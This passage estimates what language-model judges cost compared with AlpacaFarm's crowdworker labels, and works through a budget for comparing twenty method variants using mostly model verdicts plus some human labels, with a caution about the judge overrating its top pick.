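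Judging has become cheaper since AlpacaFarm. Han and Kim paid about $157 in late 2026 and collected some 60,000 replies at discounted batch-processing rates. If that sum covers all the replies, 1,000 of them cost about $2.60, averaged over cheap and expensive models. Judging a pair in both answer orders takes two replies, so 1,000 verdicts cost about $5.20. AlpacaFarm paid crowdworkers $300 per 1,000, which is 57 times as much. After discounting for 35% error, the model verdicts would be about five times cheaper.

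Human labels therefore make up most of the cost, and how much a developer saves depends on how many systems are compared using the same set of labels. Suppose a developer wants to compare twenty variants of a method on 805 instructions. At AlpacaFarm's price, human judgments for all twenty would cost $4,830. Model judgments for all twenty cost about $84, and 400 human labels for each of four randomly chosen variants cost $480. The total is about $564, less than an eighth of the price of using only human judgments.

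If people had to check every variant just as thoroughly, the labels alone would cost $2,400 and most of the saving would disappear. The cheaper plan assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the other sixteen variants as on the four. This is reasonable if all twenty are small changes to one method, but not if only some of them were trained on the judge's verdicts. The variant that the judge ranks first is the one it is most likely to have overrated, since errors in a variant's favour raise its rank. The developer should therefore keep some of the labelling budget for comparing the judge's top two variants.
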